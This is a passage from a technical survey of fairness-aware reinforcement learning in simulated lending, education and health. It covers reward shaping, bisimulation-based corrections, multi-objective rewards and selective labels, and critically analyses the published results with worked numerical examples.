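Lazri and colleagues trained agents with each of the three objectives and recorded every agent's profit, fairness penalties and rate rewards throughout training. This let them see, for example, how an agent trained only on profit affected the admission rate.

| Simulation | Without rate rewards in the objective | With all the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | The rate curve levels off much lower | All three kinds of reward improve steadily |
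| Education | With profit alone, the rate curve falls at first and only roughly regains its starting value | All three kinds of reward improve steadily |
| Health | Only small differences from the full objective | All three kinds of reward improve steadily |

The bank's rate curve combines the admission rate with the negative of the default rate. It could level off lower because the bank admits fewer people, because more borrowers default, or both. The written results don't separate these causes, so they don't show which poor policy the bank learned.

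We would also expect a higher rate curve from any competent search once the objective includes the rates, because an agent rewarded for admissions will admit more people. Profit would have to end higher with the rate rewards than without them to show that they had moved the bank away from a policy that was poor by its original standard. Lazri and colleagues report that profit improved steadily under the full objective, but not that it exceeded the profit of the agents trained on profit alone.

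The comparison also lacks a fourth objective, with profit and rate rewards but no fairness penalties. This makes it hard to tell what the rate rewards do on their own and what they do in combination with the penalties. For instance, the worked example showed that an admission reward can prevent levelling down, but levelling down is a risk mainly when there is a fairness penalty.

### Why the health simulation differed least

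In the health simulation, an insurer sets premiums, a hospital decides who gets the next free bed, and a central planner divides a budget between insurance subsidies, public health and hospitals. The main reward is the insurer's profit. The rate rewards are higher when more people have insurance and fewer fall ill or die. The fairness penalty is the standard deviation of these rates across four regions.

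Lazri and colleagues explain the small differences by the overlap between these goals. An insurer profits most when many people buy insurance and few fall ill, so training on profit already improves the rates. The published parameters make this overlap very strong. A healthy person's chance of falling ill at a given step is

$$0.4 \times (1 - \text{insured}) + 0.08 \times \text{risk score},$$

where "insured" is 1 or 0 and the risk score runs from 1 to 5. With a risk score of 3, the chance is 64% for someone without insurance and 24% for someone with it. Selling a policy therefore also prevents illness, and with it some of the hospital bills the insurer would have to pay.

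The demand for insurance may matter too, because rewarding the insured rate can change little if nearly everyone buys insurance at any price. In the simulation, the probability that a person buys it depends on family income divided by the product of the premium and the family size. The published formula needs a minus sign in the exponent to produce a probability. With that correction and both amounts in dollars, a family of three with an income of 60,000 dollars would almost certainly pay even the maximum premium of 1,000 dollars. A family of four with an income of 10,000 dollars would still pay it 92% of the time. The insurer learned to charge close to the maximum, while the planner spent heavily on subsidies and even more on public health.

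Profit and the rates are less closely connected in education. The employer's profit from each worker rises with salary up to a point and then falls, because a better-paid worker is more productive but costs more. The rate rewards include average salary, university admissions and graduation rates. An employer trained only on profit has no reason to pay more than the most profitable salary, and it doesn't benefit directly from a higher admission rate.

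Even with all the terms in the objective, the employer cut average salaries in the first half of training and then raised them. Lazri and colleagues attribute the reversal to the other agents. The planner began to pay for diversity incentives and earlier education, and the university moved money from staff salaries to scholarships and mentoring. Graduates were then better prepared and worth higher salaries. This kind of improvement needs several agents to change together, so a search that no longer tries varied policies could easily miss it.

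In how admissions affect profit, the loan simulation is closer to the education simulation than to the health one. An insurer can charge almost everyone a premium and make a profit, but a bank loses money on a borrower who stops paying after two instalments. Admitting more borrowers can therefore reduce profit unless the debt management agent has already learned to grant relief.

### A "subtle" trade-off between rewards and fairness

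To measure the trade-off between reward and fairness, Lazri and colleagues varied a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. They split $\lambda$ equally among the rewards and $1-\lambda$ equally among the fairness penalties. For each value, they trained with three random seeds and averaged the results. The table shows three values converted into profit using the bank's divisor of 89,000.

| Value of $\lambda$ | Profit worth as much as one more point of overall admissions | Profit worth as much as closing one point of the admission gap |
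|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $890 | $99 |
| 0.5 | $890 | $890 |
| 0.1 | $890 | $8,010 |

The sweep showed "only a subtle trade-off" between rewards and fairness, although its size varied between simulations. Rewards fell most when the fairness weight was much larger than the reward weight. With more moderate weights, the agents generally kept high rewards. Lazri and colleagues nevertheless call the trade-offs "critical" in the revised abstract of *MAFE*.

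The heavy losses at one end result from the reward's weights. At $\lambda = 0$, profit, admission rate and default rate have no weight, so a bank that serves both groups equally badly scores as well as one that serves both well. At values just above zero, the agents have only a weak incentive to serve both groups well.

The subtle trade-off elsewhere doesn't mean that fairness costs the bank little profit, because the reward in this sweep includes the two rates as well as profit. Compare two invented lenders:

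| | Profit | Admission rate | Default rate | Average of the three reward terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective lender | $80,000 | 60% | 5% | 0.483 |
| Generous lender | $50,000 | 98% | 8% | 0.487 |

The generous lender makes 37.5% less profit, yet its total reward is slightly higher. If a fairness penalty moved the bank to the generous policy, the sweep would show no loss in total reward, although the bank's shareholders would count the lower profit as a loss.

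A strong enough reward for overall admissions can also eliminate the gap in admission rates without a fairness penalty, because a bank that admits everyone has no such gap. The agents can then use relief to narrow the gap in default rates and the order of the queue to narrow the gap in waits. By contrast, the lender in Hardt, Price and Srebro's calculation could only move its thresholds, and it lost 30.2% of its profit under demographic parity.

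That 30.2% is also a loss of profit alone, whereas Lazri and colleagues measured the loss in a broader reward for a bank that can also help borrowers repay. Their result is good evidence that fairness requires giving up less when the institution has more ways to act, at least in a simulation where those actions work well.

### Two claims about poor local minima

Lazri and colleagues suggest using the overall admission and default rates in the loan simulation to guide the agents away from "poor local minima". When discussing the weight sweep, they say that fairness penalties can sometimes also help the agents avoid these minima and so improve the rewards.

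The three-way comparison supports the claim about rate rewards, since the loan agents without them levelled off at a lower combined rate. That evidence is fairly direct, but it concerns the rates and not profit. The evidence for the claim about fairness penalties is the weight sweep, where a larger fairness weight might go along with a higher reward. An agent that already maximised the reward terms could not increase them by also pursuing fairness, so a real increase would mean that the search with little weight on fairness had missed a better policy.

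Such increases are hard to detect reliably from averages of three runs. The difference between two of these averages must be about 2.3 times the standard deviation of a single run to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In a sweep over many weights, some averages will be higher than their neighbours by chance.

Lazri and colleagues did not map the reward landscape to test either claim. Ahmed and colleagues had done this for a simple grid by scoring policies along a line between two solutions, and they found a valley between them. The same check would work here, using a line from the poor policy to the better one. If the scores fell and then rose, there would be a barrier on that path, although a way round it might still exist. If they rose all the way, there would be no barrier on the path, and the search would more likely have stalled because its samples had become too similar.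 More variance in the sampling might then help as much as an extra reward.

The revised version also compares F-MACEM with policy-gradient methods, but the objective in that test splits its weight equally between profit and fairness and includes no rate rewards. The test therefore can't show whether rate rewards help gradient-based agents, such as the PPO lenders of the previous section. Those agents might well benefit more, because they face the plateaus near zero approvals that the cross-entropy method largely avoids.

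### Lending to nearly everyone

With all six terms in the objective, the admissions agent lowered its threshold over the 40 epochs until it approved nearly every applicant. The debt management agent learned to give moderate relief, since too little would have led to widespread defaults and too much would have cut into profit. It also adjusted the relief by group, which brought the two groups' default rates close together.

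Lazri and colleagues then compared the trained agents with a fixed policy tuned by grid search. They first searched for the best pair of one threshold and one level of relief for everyone, and then for group-specific adjustments to that pair. The best policy had a threshold of zero for both groups, with relief of 12% for the advantaged group and 18% for the disadvantaged one. The queue was in random order, which made the groups' average waits equal.

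This fixed policy already scored well. Letting the agents learn raised the score further, and training all three together gave the highest score. If nearly everyone was already getting approved, most of the gain probably came from better relief and a better order in the queue. The grid search also led to admitting everyone, even though it doesn't follow a gradient or narrow its samples. Universal admission is therefore close to the best policy for this objective, not an accident of how F-MACEM searches.

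It is less clear whether universal admission is also best for profit. The table shows invented profits, in thousands of dollars, for four simple policies in two worlds.

| Policy | Profit in world 1 | Profit in world 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold, no relief | 50 | 50 |
| Strict threshold, relief | 48 | 48 |
| Admit everyone, no relief | 20 | 20 |
| Admit everyone, relief | 60 | 40 |

In both worlds, if an agent starts with a strict threshold and no relief, admitting everyone lowers profit by 30 and adding relief alone lowers it by 2. An agent that makes one change at a time therefore keeps its starting policy. In world 1, that policy is a poor local optimum because making both changes would raise profit to 60, but in world 2 it is the most profitable of the four policies.

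If the bank also receives a reward of 40 for admitting everyone, lowering the threshold alone raises the total reward from 50 to 60. Adding relief then raises it to 100 in world 1 and 80 in world 2. The admission reward leads the agent to the same policy in both worlds, but that policy increases profit in world 1 and gives up 10 in profit for more admissions in world 2.

The results for the simulated bank fit both worlds. In favour of the first, borrowers' scores rise by 100 points with each repaid loan, relief prevents many defaults at little cost, and an episode is long enough for the bank to benefit from stronger customers. In favour of the second, with equal weights, admitting everyone is worth 44,500 dollars more in the objective than admitting half of applicants, which is enough to outweigh a large loss of profit. Lazri and colleagues explain the falling threshold by its effect on the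 admission reward, not on profit. An overall admission rate also isn't one of the shaping terms that leave the best policy unchanged.

Their grid search could have settled much of this question. It scored each combination of threshold and relief, and every score included the bank's profit. Ranking the same combinations by profit alone would show whether the most profitable bank also admits everyone. If it does, the admission reward led the search to a policy the bank should have wanted anyway. If the most profitable threshold is well above zero, the reward changed what counted as success, and the bank would give up the difference in profit. At 52 seconds per episode, a grid of 11 thresholds and 11 levels of relief would take less than two hours to run once.

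## Reward corrections: when an added term changes the goal

The results for the bank in *MAFE* didn't show whether its admission reward only helped the search or changed which policy was best. One kind of added term provably cannot change the best policy.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Programmers often add rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal, a practice known as reward shaping, but the added rewards can teach it to do something else. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards its goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

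Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that rules this out. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the term

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With this bonus, the best policies are exactly the ones that were best without it, provided that the potential is zero wherever an episode ends.

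The proof adds up the bonuses over an episode that visits the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The potential at the end is zero, which leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. If the episode never ends, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ goes to zero as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains.

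Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that no other form of bonus has this guarantee when the designer doesn't know the transition rule and the original rewards.

### A loan with three states

The investment candidate from the first section is an applicant whose first loan loses the lender 7 dollars and whose second earns 12. The applicant is in one of three states: new, returning after a first loan, or gone. The applicant leaves for good after any refusal or after the second loan. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the two loans are together worth $-7 + 0.5 \times 12 = -1$ dollar, so the lender does best to refuse the first loan.

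In this example, the potential is 4 for a new applicant, 10 for a returning one and 0 for one who has left. The added term is then 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1 for the first loan, −4 for refusing a new applicant and −10 for either decision about a returning applicant. The table compares this with a bonus of $1 for every approval.

| Policy | Profit alone | With the potential-based bonus | With 1 dollar per approval |
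|---|---|---|---|
| Approve both loans | −1 | −5 | 0.5 |
| Approve the first, refuse the second | −7 | −11 | −6 |
| Refuse at once | 0 | −4 | 0 |

The potential-based bonus lowers every return by 4, so refusing remains the best policy. The plain bonus makes lending the best policy, even though the lender still loses money by lending.

Shaping helps when lending is worthwhile but the learner has not learned this yet. With $\gamma = 0.9$, two loans are worth 3.8 dollars. Without shaping, a learner that has not learned the value of second loans compares −7 for approving with 0 for refusing, so it refuses. With the same potentials, it compares −2 with −4 and approves. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard algorithms, this kind of bonus has the same effect as starting the learner with better estimates of each action's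 value.

Potential-based shaping can only give the learner a head start. In the version of this example where the lender approved with probability $q$ in both rounds, its return was $19q^2 - 14q$, with a local optimum at $q = 0$. The potential-based bonus changes the return to $19q^2 - 14q - 4$, which has the same local optimum. When $q$ is near zero, the lender earns a bonus on the first loan and then loses it by refusing the second. So potential-based shaping can't remove a true local optimum. It can only help a learner whose estimates are poor, as those of real learners usually are.

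Even that help is unreliable. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained PPO agents to cross small grids, some with a line of deadly lava. A potential based on the shortest open path sped up learning on the lava grid, but one based on straight-line distance did not, and more than doubled early deaths. All the potentials were negative except at the end of an episode, where they had to be zero, so stepping into lava ended the episode and gave the agent an immediate bonus. A lending simulation that ends when the bank runs out of money could reward bankruptcy in the same way. In another 20 runs, the agents received a bonus for each step towards the goal and no penalty for steps away, and none of them learned the task.

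### Why rates and disparities don't fit the formula

A reward for approvals cannot be potential-based. When the lender decides on a returning applicant, approval and refusal both lead to the same state, in which the applicant has left. A potential-based bonus depends only on the states before and after the decision, so it must be the same for approval and refusal, but a reward for approvals is given only when the lender approves.

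Keeping a running admission rate in the state doesn't solve the problem. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* distinguishes a direct reward, which depends on the level of some quantity, from a potential-based one, which rewards improvement in it (its examples come from robot control). Suppose the potential is 0.2 times the admission rate so far, without discounting. A lender whose rate climbs from zero to 60% gains 0.12 along the way, but the potential must be zero at the end, so the last step subtracts 0.12. If the designer leaves out this subtraction, the lender keeps the 0.12, and the bonus becomes an ordinary reward for a high admission rate. Leaving it out has the same effect when the bonus is for a low default rate or a small disparity.

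In some problems, these terms leave the best policy unchanged. In the worked example, without a fairness penalty, an admission reward between 0.09 and 0.415 encouraged the untrained lender to lend, but the best policy was still to approve only good applicants.

Another option is to phase out the added reward during training, so that the agent finishes with the original objective. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes such a method by Behboudian and colleagues, who proposed it after showing that an earlier technique for converting rewards into potential form could change the best policy. A lender could also use this method to test the effect of the admission reward. If the agent kept lending to the same people after the reward was removed, the reward had probably only helped it find that policy.

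### The Bisimulator: a correction that the software learns

In the methods so far, a person specifies the extra reward term. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, the Bisimulator, that learns the term instead. It changes the lender's reward until the two groups look alike to the learner, then trains an ordinary agent without any fairness constraint.

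"Alike" has a precise meaning here. A bisimulation metric is a distance between states that is small when they bring similar rewards and lead to similar futures. For an applicant in state $s_i$ from group $g_i$ and another in state $s_j$ from group $g_j$, the distance under policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$d(i,j) = \left|R^\pi(s_i,g_i) - R^\pi(s_j,g_j)\right| + \gamma\, W_d(\tau_i, \tau_j).$$

$R^\pi$ is the expected reward, and $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$ are the probabilities of the next states. $W_d$ is the Kantorovich distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. It measures that distance with $d$ itself, so the definition is recursive, and repeating the calculation converges to $d$. If two applicants' rewards always differ by 0.2 and their next states are always as far apart as their current states, then $d = 0.2 + 0.9d$ at $\gamma = 0.9$,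 so $d = 2$.

This distance limits how far apart the returns can be:

$$\left|V^\pi(s_i,g_i) - V^\pi(s_j,g_j)\right| \le d(i,j),$$

where $V^\pi$ is the expected return from that state. The returns can differ only through the present reward or through what follows, and the two parts of the distance cover both. Shrinking the average distance between groups therefore tightens the limit on the gap in their returns. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues call equal returns "demographic parity", but this is a different requirement from equal admission rates. A lender that refuses everyone meets both.

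The new reward is

$$R(s,a,g) = R_{\text{original}}(s,a) + \alpha\, R_\phi(s,a,g),$$

where $R_\phi$ is a learned correction that depends on the applicant's group and $\alpha$ is its weight. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the applicants, decisions and rewards.
2. Match the lowest quarter of one group with the lowest quarter of the other, and so on up, because the groups' scores may hardly overlap.
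3. Adjust the correction to bring the matched rewards closer together.
4. Adjust what the agent observes, to bring the matched next states closer together.
5. Update the policy with a standard algorithm such as PPO.

In the fourth step, the software changes how many points the agent sees each group's credit scores gain after a repaid loan or lose after a default. The borrowers' real scores and their chances of repaying don't change. The software learned to show the agent larger gains and smaller losses for the disadvantaged group, much as a bank might override a credit score it considers misleading.

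The correction isn't potential-based, because it can change the reward by different amounts for approving and refusing the same applicant. Its guarantee also limits only the distance between returns that include the correction. Suppose a loan earns the bank 0.6 on average in group A and 0.2 in group B. Adding 0.4 to the reward for every loan in B makes the average rewards equal and encourages lending to B. Subtracting 0.4 from the reward for every loan in A also makes them equal, but discourages lending to A. The distance is zero in both cases, although the bank's actual profits from the two groups could remain as unequal as before.

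### What happened in lending and admissions

The lending test used 1,000 simulated people and 10,000 decisions per episode. Credit scores ran from 1 to 7, with repayment probabilities from 30% to 90%. The lender gained 1 on a repaid loan and lost 1 on a default. Recall is the true positive rate, and the credit gap is the Kantorovich distance between the groups' final scores.

| Method | Profit | Recall, advantaged group | Recall, disadvantaged group | Credit gap |
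|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on profit alone | 3,869 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 3.02 |
| PPO with the Bisimulator | 3,583 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| PPO with the reward correction only | 3,568 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.22 |
| Xu and colleagues' method | 3,636 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 2.28 |
| A-PPO | 3,366 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 2.31 |
| Equal-opportunity rule | 3,794 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 2.71 |

The Bisimulator closed the recall gap and cut the credit gap by about a quarter, but it earned 7% less profit than PPO. Changing the reward alone worked just as well, so the adjusted observations seem to have added little.

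A recall of 1.00 in both groups is suspicious, though. Even people with the lowest score repay 30% of the time, and the lender can't tell in advance which ones will, so it can approve everyone who would repay only by approving practically everyone. Both versions of the Bisimulator and Xu and colleagues' method ended with nearly the same profit and credit gap, as one would expect if all three had learned this policy. A lender that approves every applicant would have been the natural comparison, but Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues did not include one.

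Approving everyone costs the lender little here because a default loses no more than a repaid loan earns. If the lender approved all 10,000 applicants, a profit of 3,583 means about 68% repaid. If a default lost four times as much as a repaid loan earned, the same loans would lose an average of about 0.6 each.

In a second version, repayment also depended on conscientiousness, a trait the lender couldn't see. This time the Bisimulator earned more than plain PPO (2,116 against 2,013), and the disadvantaged group's recall rose from 0.35 to 1.00. PPO, trained only for profit, had evidently settled on a poor policy that refused most of the disadvantaged group's good applicants. The correction got PPO out of that policy without lowering profit, but changing the algorithm also raised profit. DQN, which learns to estimate the value of each action, earned 2,131 when trained on profit alone, with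 a recall of 0.46 for the disadvantaged group. The Bisimulator's extra profit therefore reflects PPO's training more than any advantage of fairness. With only the reward correction, PPO earned 2,082, too close to its original result to count as a clear gain.

In the college test, applicants could pay to raise their test scores, and one group had less money to do so. Plain PPO admitted all the advantaged applicants who would have succeeded but only 22% of the disadvantaged ones. With the Bisimulator, recall was 1.00 for both groups, and the average cost of getting admitted fell from 1.83 to 1.18 for the disadvantaged group. The college's return hardly changed (192 against 194). The reward-only version again did about as well, with a return of 191 and a cost of 1.16.

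These college figures are hard to interpret. According to the published description, the college gains 1 for admitting someone who succeeds, loses 1 for rejecting someone who would have succeeded, and loses nothing for admitting someone who fails. Admitting everyone would then be the best policy, with or without a fairness correction. With the published scores, that policy would earn about 550, but no method earned much more than 200, so the reward in the experiment was probably different from the one described.

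No direct retest of the Bisimulator seems to have appeared since. Valdrighi and colleagues (2026) point out that, like other methods of its kind, it assumes the lender can learn who would have repaid. In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the usual bisimulation metric can't represent certain distinctive situations. They also found that it gives fixed weights to differences in reward and in next states, although the importance of these differences changes during training. There is also no proof that the Bisimulator's training converges, since the distance and the policy depend on each other.

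### Measuring what happens to the borrowers

The Bisimulator compares what the lender earns from each group. Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*, argue that this is the wrong quantity to compare, because a default hurts the lender and the borrower by different amounts. The mismatch is greater in criminal sentencing, where judge and defendant want opposite things. Equal returns for the lender can also hide harm to borrowers. Blandin and Kash simulate borrowers in one group who use up their savings to repay, so their credit scores fall even though the lender makes a profit.

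They therefore give the agent three rewards:

$$R = \lambda_D R_D + \lambda_Q R_Q + \lambda_F R_F.$$

$R_D$ is the lender's profit and $R_Q$ is the sum of the two groups' credit scores. $R_F$ rewards equality:

$$R_F = 1 + |Y^\Delta_t| - |Y^\Delta_{t+1}|,$$

where $Y^\Delta_t$ is the difference between the groups' scores, added up from the start of the episode to step $t$. This looks like a potential-based bonus, and without discounting it does telescope. But its value at the end is the final gap, not zero, so it changes the goal, as Blandin and Kash intend.

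Their main worry is levelling down. Under the "no-harm" principle, a method must not lower one group's scores for the sake of equality without raising another's. For their proofs, Blandin and Kash define harm as a lower expected total score than the group would have under the profit-maximising policy. They prove that the disadvantaged group suffers no harm if $\lambda_Q = \lambda_F$. The reason is a piece of algebra. If the groups' total scores are $Y_0$ and $Y_1$, then

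$$Y_0 + Y_1 - |Y_1 - Y_0| = 2\min(Y_0, Y_1).$$

With equal weights, the agent maximises profit plus a reward for the lower of the two groups' totals. A policy that left the worse-off group with less than it gets under the profit-maximising policy would reduce that reward without raising profit, so it couldn't be the best. The better-off group has less protection. If the profit-maximising totals are 5 and 8, the agent may prefer 6 and 6, where the worse-off group gains 1 and the better-off group loses 2.

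The proof doesn't hold when outcomes are uncertain, because it replaces the average size of the gap between the groups with the gap between their averages. Suppose that under the profit-maximising policy the disadvantaged group's total is 0 or 4 with equal probability, while the other group's is always 3. The lower of the two totals is then 0 or 3, which averages 1.5. A policy that gives the disadvantaged group 1.8 every time raises that average to 1.8, so the agent may prefer it, but the group's own average falls from 2 to 1.8. This matters less in a large population, where chance variation mostly averages out.

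The trade-off this approach requires varies a great deal. In their 2022 workshop paper, *Fairness Over Utilities Via Multi-Objective Rewards*, Blandin and Kash tested an early version on a lender making ten decisions. Credit scores ran from 0 to 2, and repaid loans raised the disadvantaged group's scores less often.

| Objective | Lender's profit | Mean score, disadvantaged group | Mean score, advantaged group | Gap |
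|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 0.937 | 0.648 | 0.745 | 0.097 |
| Profit, with an equal-opportunity constraint | 0.860 | 0.531 | 0.713 | 0.182 |
| Profit and scores | 0.625 | 0.883 | 0.782 | 0.101 |
| Profit, scores and equality | 0.278 | 0.906 | 0.839 | 0.067 |

The constraint required similar approval rates among qualified applicants in the two groups, but the same decision affected the groups' scores differently. The constraint cost the lender 8% of its profit, left both groups worse off, and almost doubled the gap between them. The three-part reward helped both groups and narrowed the gap, but cost the lender 70% of its profit.

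Each episode in the 2024 paper has only two decisions, and in all three of its scenarios the three-part reward with equal weights raised both groups' scores for a small loss of profit. In both papers, Blandin and Kash calculated the best policies exactly, so no learner could get stuck in a poor local optimum, and the differences between policies come entirely from the goals.

### Whose judgement is in the reward?

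All of these corrections can be criticised for hiding a value judgement. Someone has decided how much profit a fairer result is worth, but the word "correction" suggests that they have only fixed a technical error in the original reward. Blandin and Kash acknowledge that their weights are "selected, as opposed to computed". The criticism largely doesn't apply to potential-based shaping, which doesn't change the ranking of policies.

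The reply is that rewarding only profit is a judgement too. In the three-part reward, it corresponds to weights of 1, 0 and 0, so borrowers' scores matter only where they affect profit. This is a good answer to anyone who treats profit as the neutral choice, but it doesn't justify any other set of weights. A critic could also accept it and still hold that legislators, not a bank's engineers, should set the weights.

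The no-harm requirement measures harm relative to the profit-maximising policy, and that choice of baseline is itself a judgement. If the profit-maximising policy steadily lowers a group's scores, a new policy that lowers them equally fast does no harm by this definition. In Liu and colleagues' terms, the requirement prevents relative harm but allows active harm.

Some of these judgements are easier to inspect than others. Anyone can read three published weights and argue about them, but the Bisimulator's correction is the output of a trained neural network, multiplied by 5 in the PPO version. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues suggest that a regulator could make such adjustments instead of the lender, but the regulator would first have to find out how much the network changes the reward for a loan to each group.

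## A lender that sees repayment only from the people it approves

A penalty on the gap in true positive rates depends on how many rejected applicants would have repaid. Yu and colleagues could count those people because they simulated them. A real lender observes whether people repay only if it approves them. This problem is known as selective labels, where the "label" is the outcome, repaid or defaulted.

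A lender can lack repayment data for most of its applicants. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) describes a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit, accepted 4,000 and recorded 169 defaults, a default rate of 4.2%. If the bank had accepted everyone, the rate could have been anywhere from 1.7% (if none of the 5,780 rejected applicants had defaulted) to 61% (if all of them had). The bank rejected the people it considered riskiest, so the rate would probably have been above 4.2%, but its records don't show how far above.

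Lenders often fill in the missing outcomes with estimates, a practice called reject inference. Most methods for fair prediction don't do this, according to *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021). In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi and colleagues study how missing outcomes affect a learning agent with a fairness penalty.

### A gap that the lender's records don't show

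Suppose a lender has these two groups of applicants:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 80 | 60 |
| Approved | 75 | 25 |
| Approved and repaid | 72 | 24 |
| Default rate | 4% | 4% |
| True positive rate among approved applicants | 100% | 100% |
| True positive rate among all applicants | 90% | 40% |

The true gap is 50 percentage points, but the two groups have the same default rate in the lender's records. If the lender calculates true positive rates from approved applicants alone, it gets 100% for both groups, because it approved everyone in that sample. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that this measured gap is zero for every policy, however unfair. A penalty on the measured gap is therefore always zero, so the agent in effect trains on profit alone.

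Approving few people also makes the observed default rate unreliable. Group B's 4% comes from one default in 25 loans. If its true default rate were 10%, 25 loans would still produce one default or none about 27% of the time.

Two other fairness measures in the paper have the same weakness. Accuracy parity compares the share of correct decisions in each group, and qualification parity compares the share of people who would repay. Either measure can be equal among approved applicants but unequal among all applicants. Demographic parity avoids the problem because it requires only a count of approvals.

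### Filling in the missing outcomes

SELLF, the method Valdrighi and colleagues propose, trains a second model to predict whether each rejected applicant would have repaid. SELLF then calculates the disparity from real outcomes for approved applicants and predicted outcomes for the rest.

Bad predictions can hide a gap as effectively as missing data. In the example, 8 of the 25 rejected applicants in group A and 36 of the 75 in group B would have repaid. If the predictor is correct for group A but predicts that only 3 of the 75 in group B would repay, the measured true positive rates are 72/80 = 90% and 24/27 = 89%. The measured gap is then about one percentage point, although the true gap is still 50.

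For accuracy parity and qualification parity, the measured gap differs from the true one by

$$\left| r_A\,\epsilon_A - r_B\,\epsilon_B \right|,$$

where $r$ is a group's rejection rate and $\epsilon$ is the predictor's average error on the people rejected. Equal opportunity has a more complicated formula with the same two ingredients. The lender can therefore make its measurement more reliable either by predicting better or by rejecting fewer people.

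SELLF splits the permitted disparity equally between the measured gap and the sum of the two groups' $r\,|\epsilon|$, so if the true gap must stay below 0.05, each must stay below 0.025. A lender that rejects 60% of each group needs a predictor with an average error of at most about 2 percentage points, while a lender that rejects 10% can use one with an average error of up to 12.5 points.

The lender can't observe the predictor's error on rejected applicants, so SELLF estimates it from people whom the agent approved at some point in training. Each of them gets a weight $w$, which is higher if people with the same features are more common among the rejected than among the approved. The resulting bound for group $i$ is, apart from a logarithmic factor,

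$$\epsilon_i \le \hat\epsilon_i + C\,\sqrt{d_i}\;N_i^{-3/8},$$

where $\hat\epsilon_i$ is the weighted estimate, $N_i$ is the number of approved applicants and $C$ is a constant. The quantity $d_i$ is the average of $w^2$ among approved applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues call it the Rényi divergence, and it measures how different the rejected people are from the approved ones. The bound works only if everyone the lender might reject has had some chance of approval.

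The published proof has a gap because it bounds the error only from above but then uses this as a bound on the error's absolute value. In the example, the predictor underestimated repayment in group B with an error of −0.44, which an upper bound doesn't rule out. A matching lower bound would probably fix the proof.

### How the Rényi term rewards approval

SELLF trains with PPO and has two weights of its own. $\beta_1$ is the penalty weight on the measured disparity, which SELLF subtracts from the advantage estimate as A-PPO does. $\beta_2$ is the weight on a term that adds up $r_i\,d_i$ over the groups. (The main text adds this term to the objective, but the pseudocode subtracts it, which is what makes it a penalty.)

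To see what the term does, take a group that is half strong applicants and half weak ones, and a lender that has only ever used one policy:

| Chance of approval, strong and weak | Rejection rate $r$ | Divergence $d$ | $r \times d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 10% | 50% | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| 90%, 30% | 40% | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| 90%, 90% | 10% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 10%, 10% | 90% | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Under the policy in the top row, each weak applicant who gets a loan has to represent nine who don't. Approving a few more weak applicants cuts the penalty by more than two thirds. An admission reward, like the one in *MAFE*, would be the same for every approval, whereas the Rényi term most rewards approving the kind of applicant the lender knows least about.

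The bottom row shows a limitation of the penalty, which is that a lender can also shrink it by refusing nearly everyone, because the approved and rejected groups then look alike. Multiplying by the rejection rate makes approving applicants the better way to reduce this term, but if defaults are expensive enough, the agent may still refuse most applicants.

Valdrighi and colleagues introduced the term to keep the disparity estimate reliable, but it also makes the agent explore. Exploration matters because the lender discovers a mistaken approval when the borrower defaults, but never finds out that an applicant it rejected would have repaid. *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (2023) explains that optimistic predictions replace self-perpetuating mistakes with self-correcting ones, though they cause more bad loans early in training. According to *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*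 (2019), a lender that starts with a fixed rule for accepting and rejecting may never reach the best policy by updating that rule, and needs to approve some applicants at random while it learns.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested five values of $\beta_2$ in a lending simulation with accuracy parity, holding $\beta_1$ at 5 and training 25 times with each:

| $\beta_2$ | Difference between true and measured disparity | True disparity |
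|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.01 and 0.05 | Grew early in training and ended above 0.01 | Between the other two |
| 0.1 | Approached zero | Lowest |
| 0.2 | Approached zero | Highest |

Without the Rényi term, the largest weight $w$ was over 150 in the disadvantaged group and about 10 in the advantaged group. The disadvantaged group's estimate therefore depended heavily on a few unusual borrowers. With the term at 0.2, the lender approved too many people. Its measurements were accurate because it had few missing outcomes to fill in, but the disparity they measured was large.

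The choice of fairness measure partly explains this. An agent that approves everyone makes the right decision only for people who repay, so its accuracy gap equals the gap in repayment rates, which was 0.43 at the start of this simulation. Under equal opportunity, the same policy would have had no gap.

### What equal opportunity cost in lending

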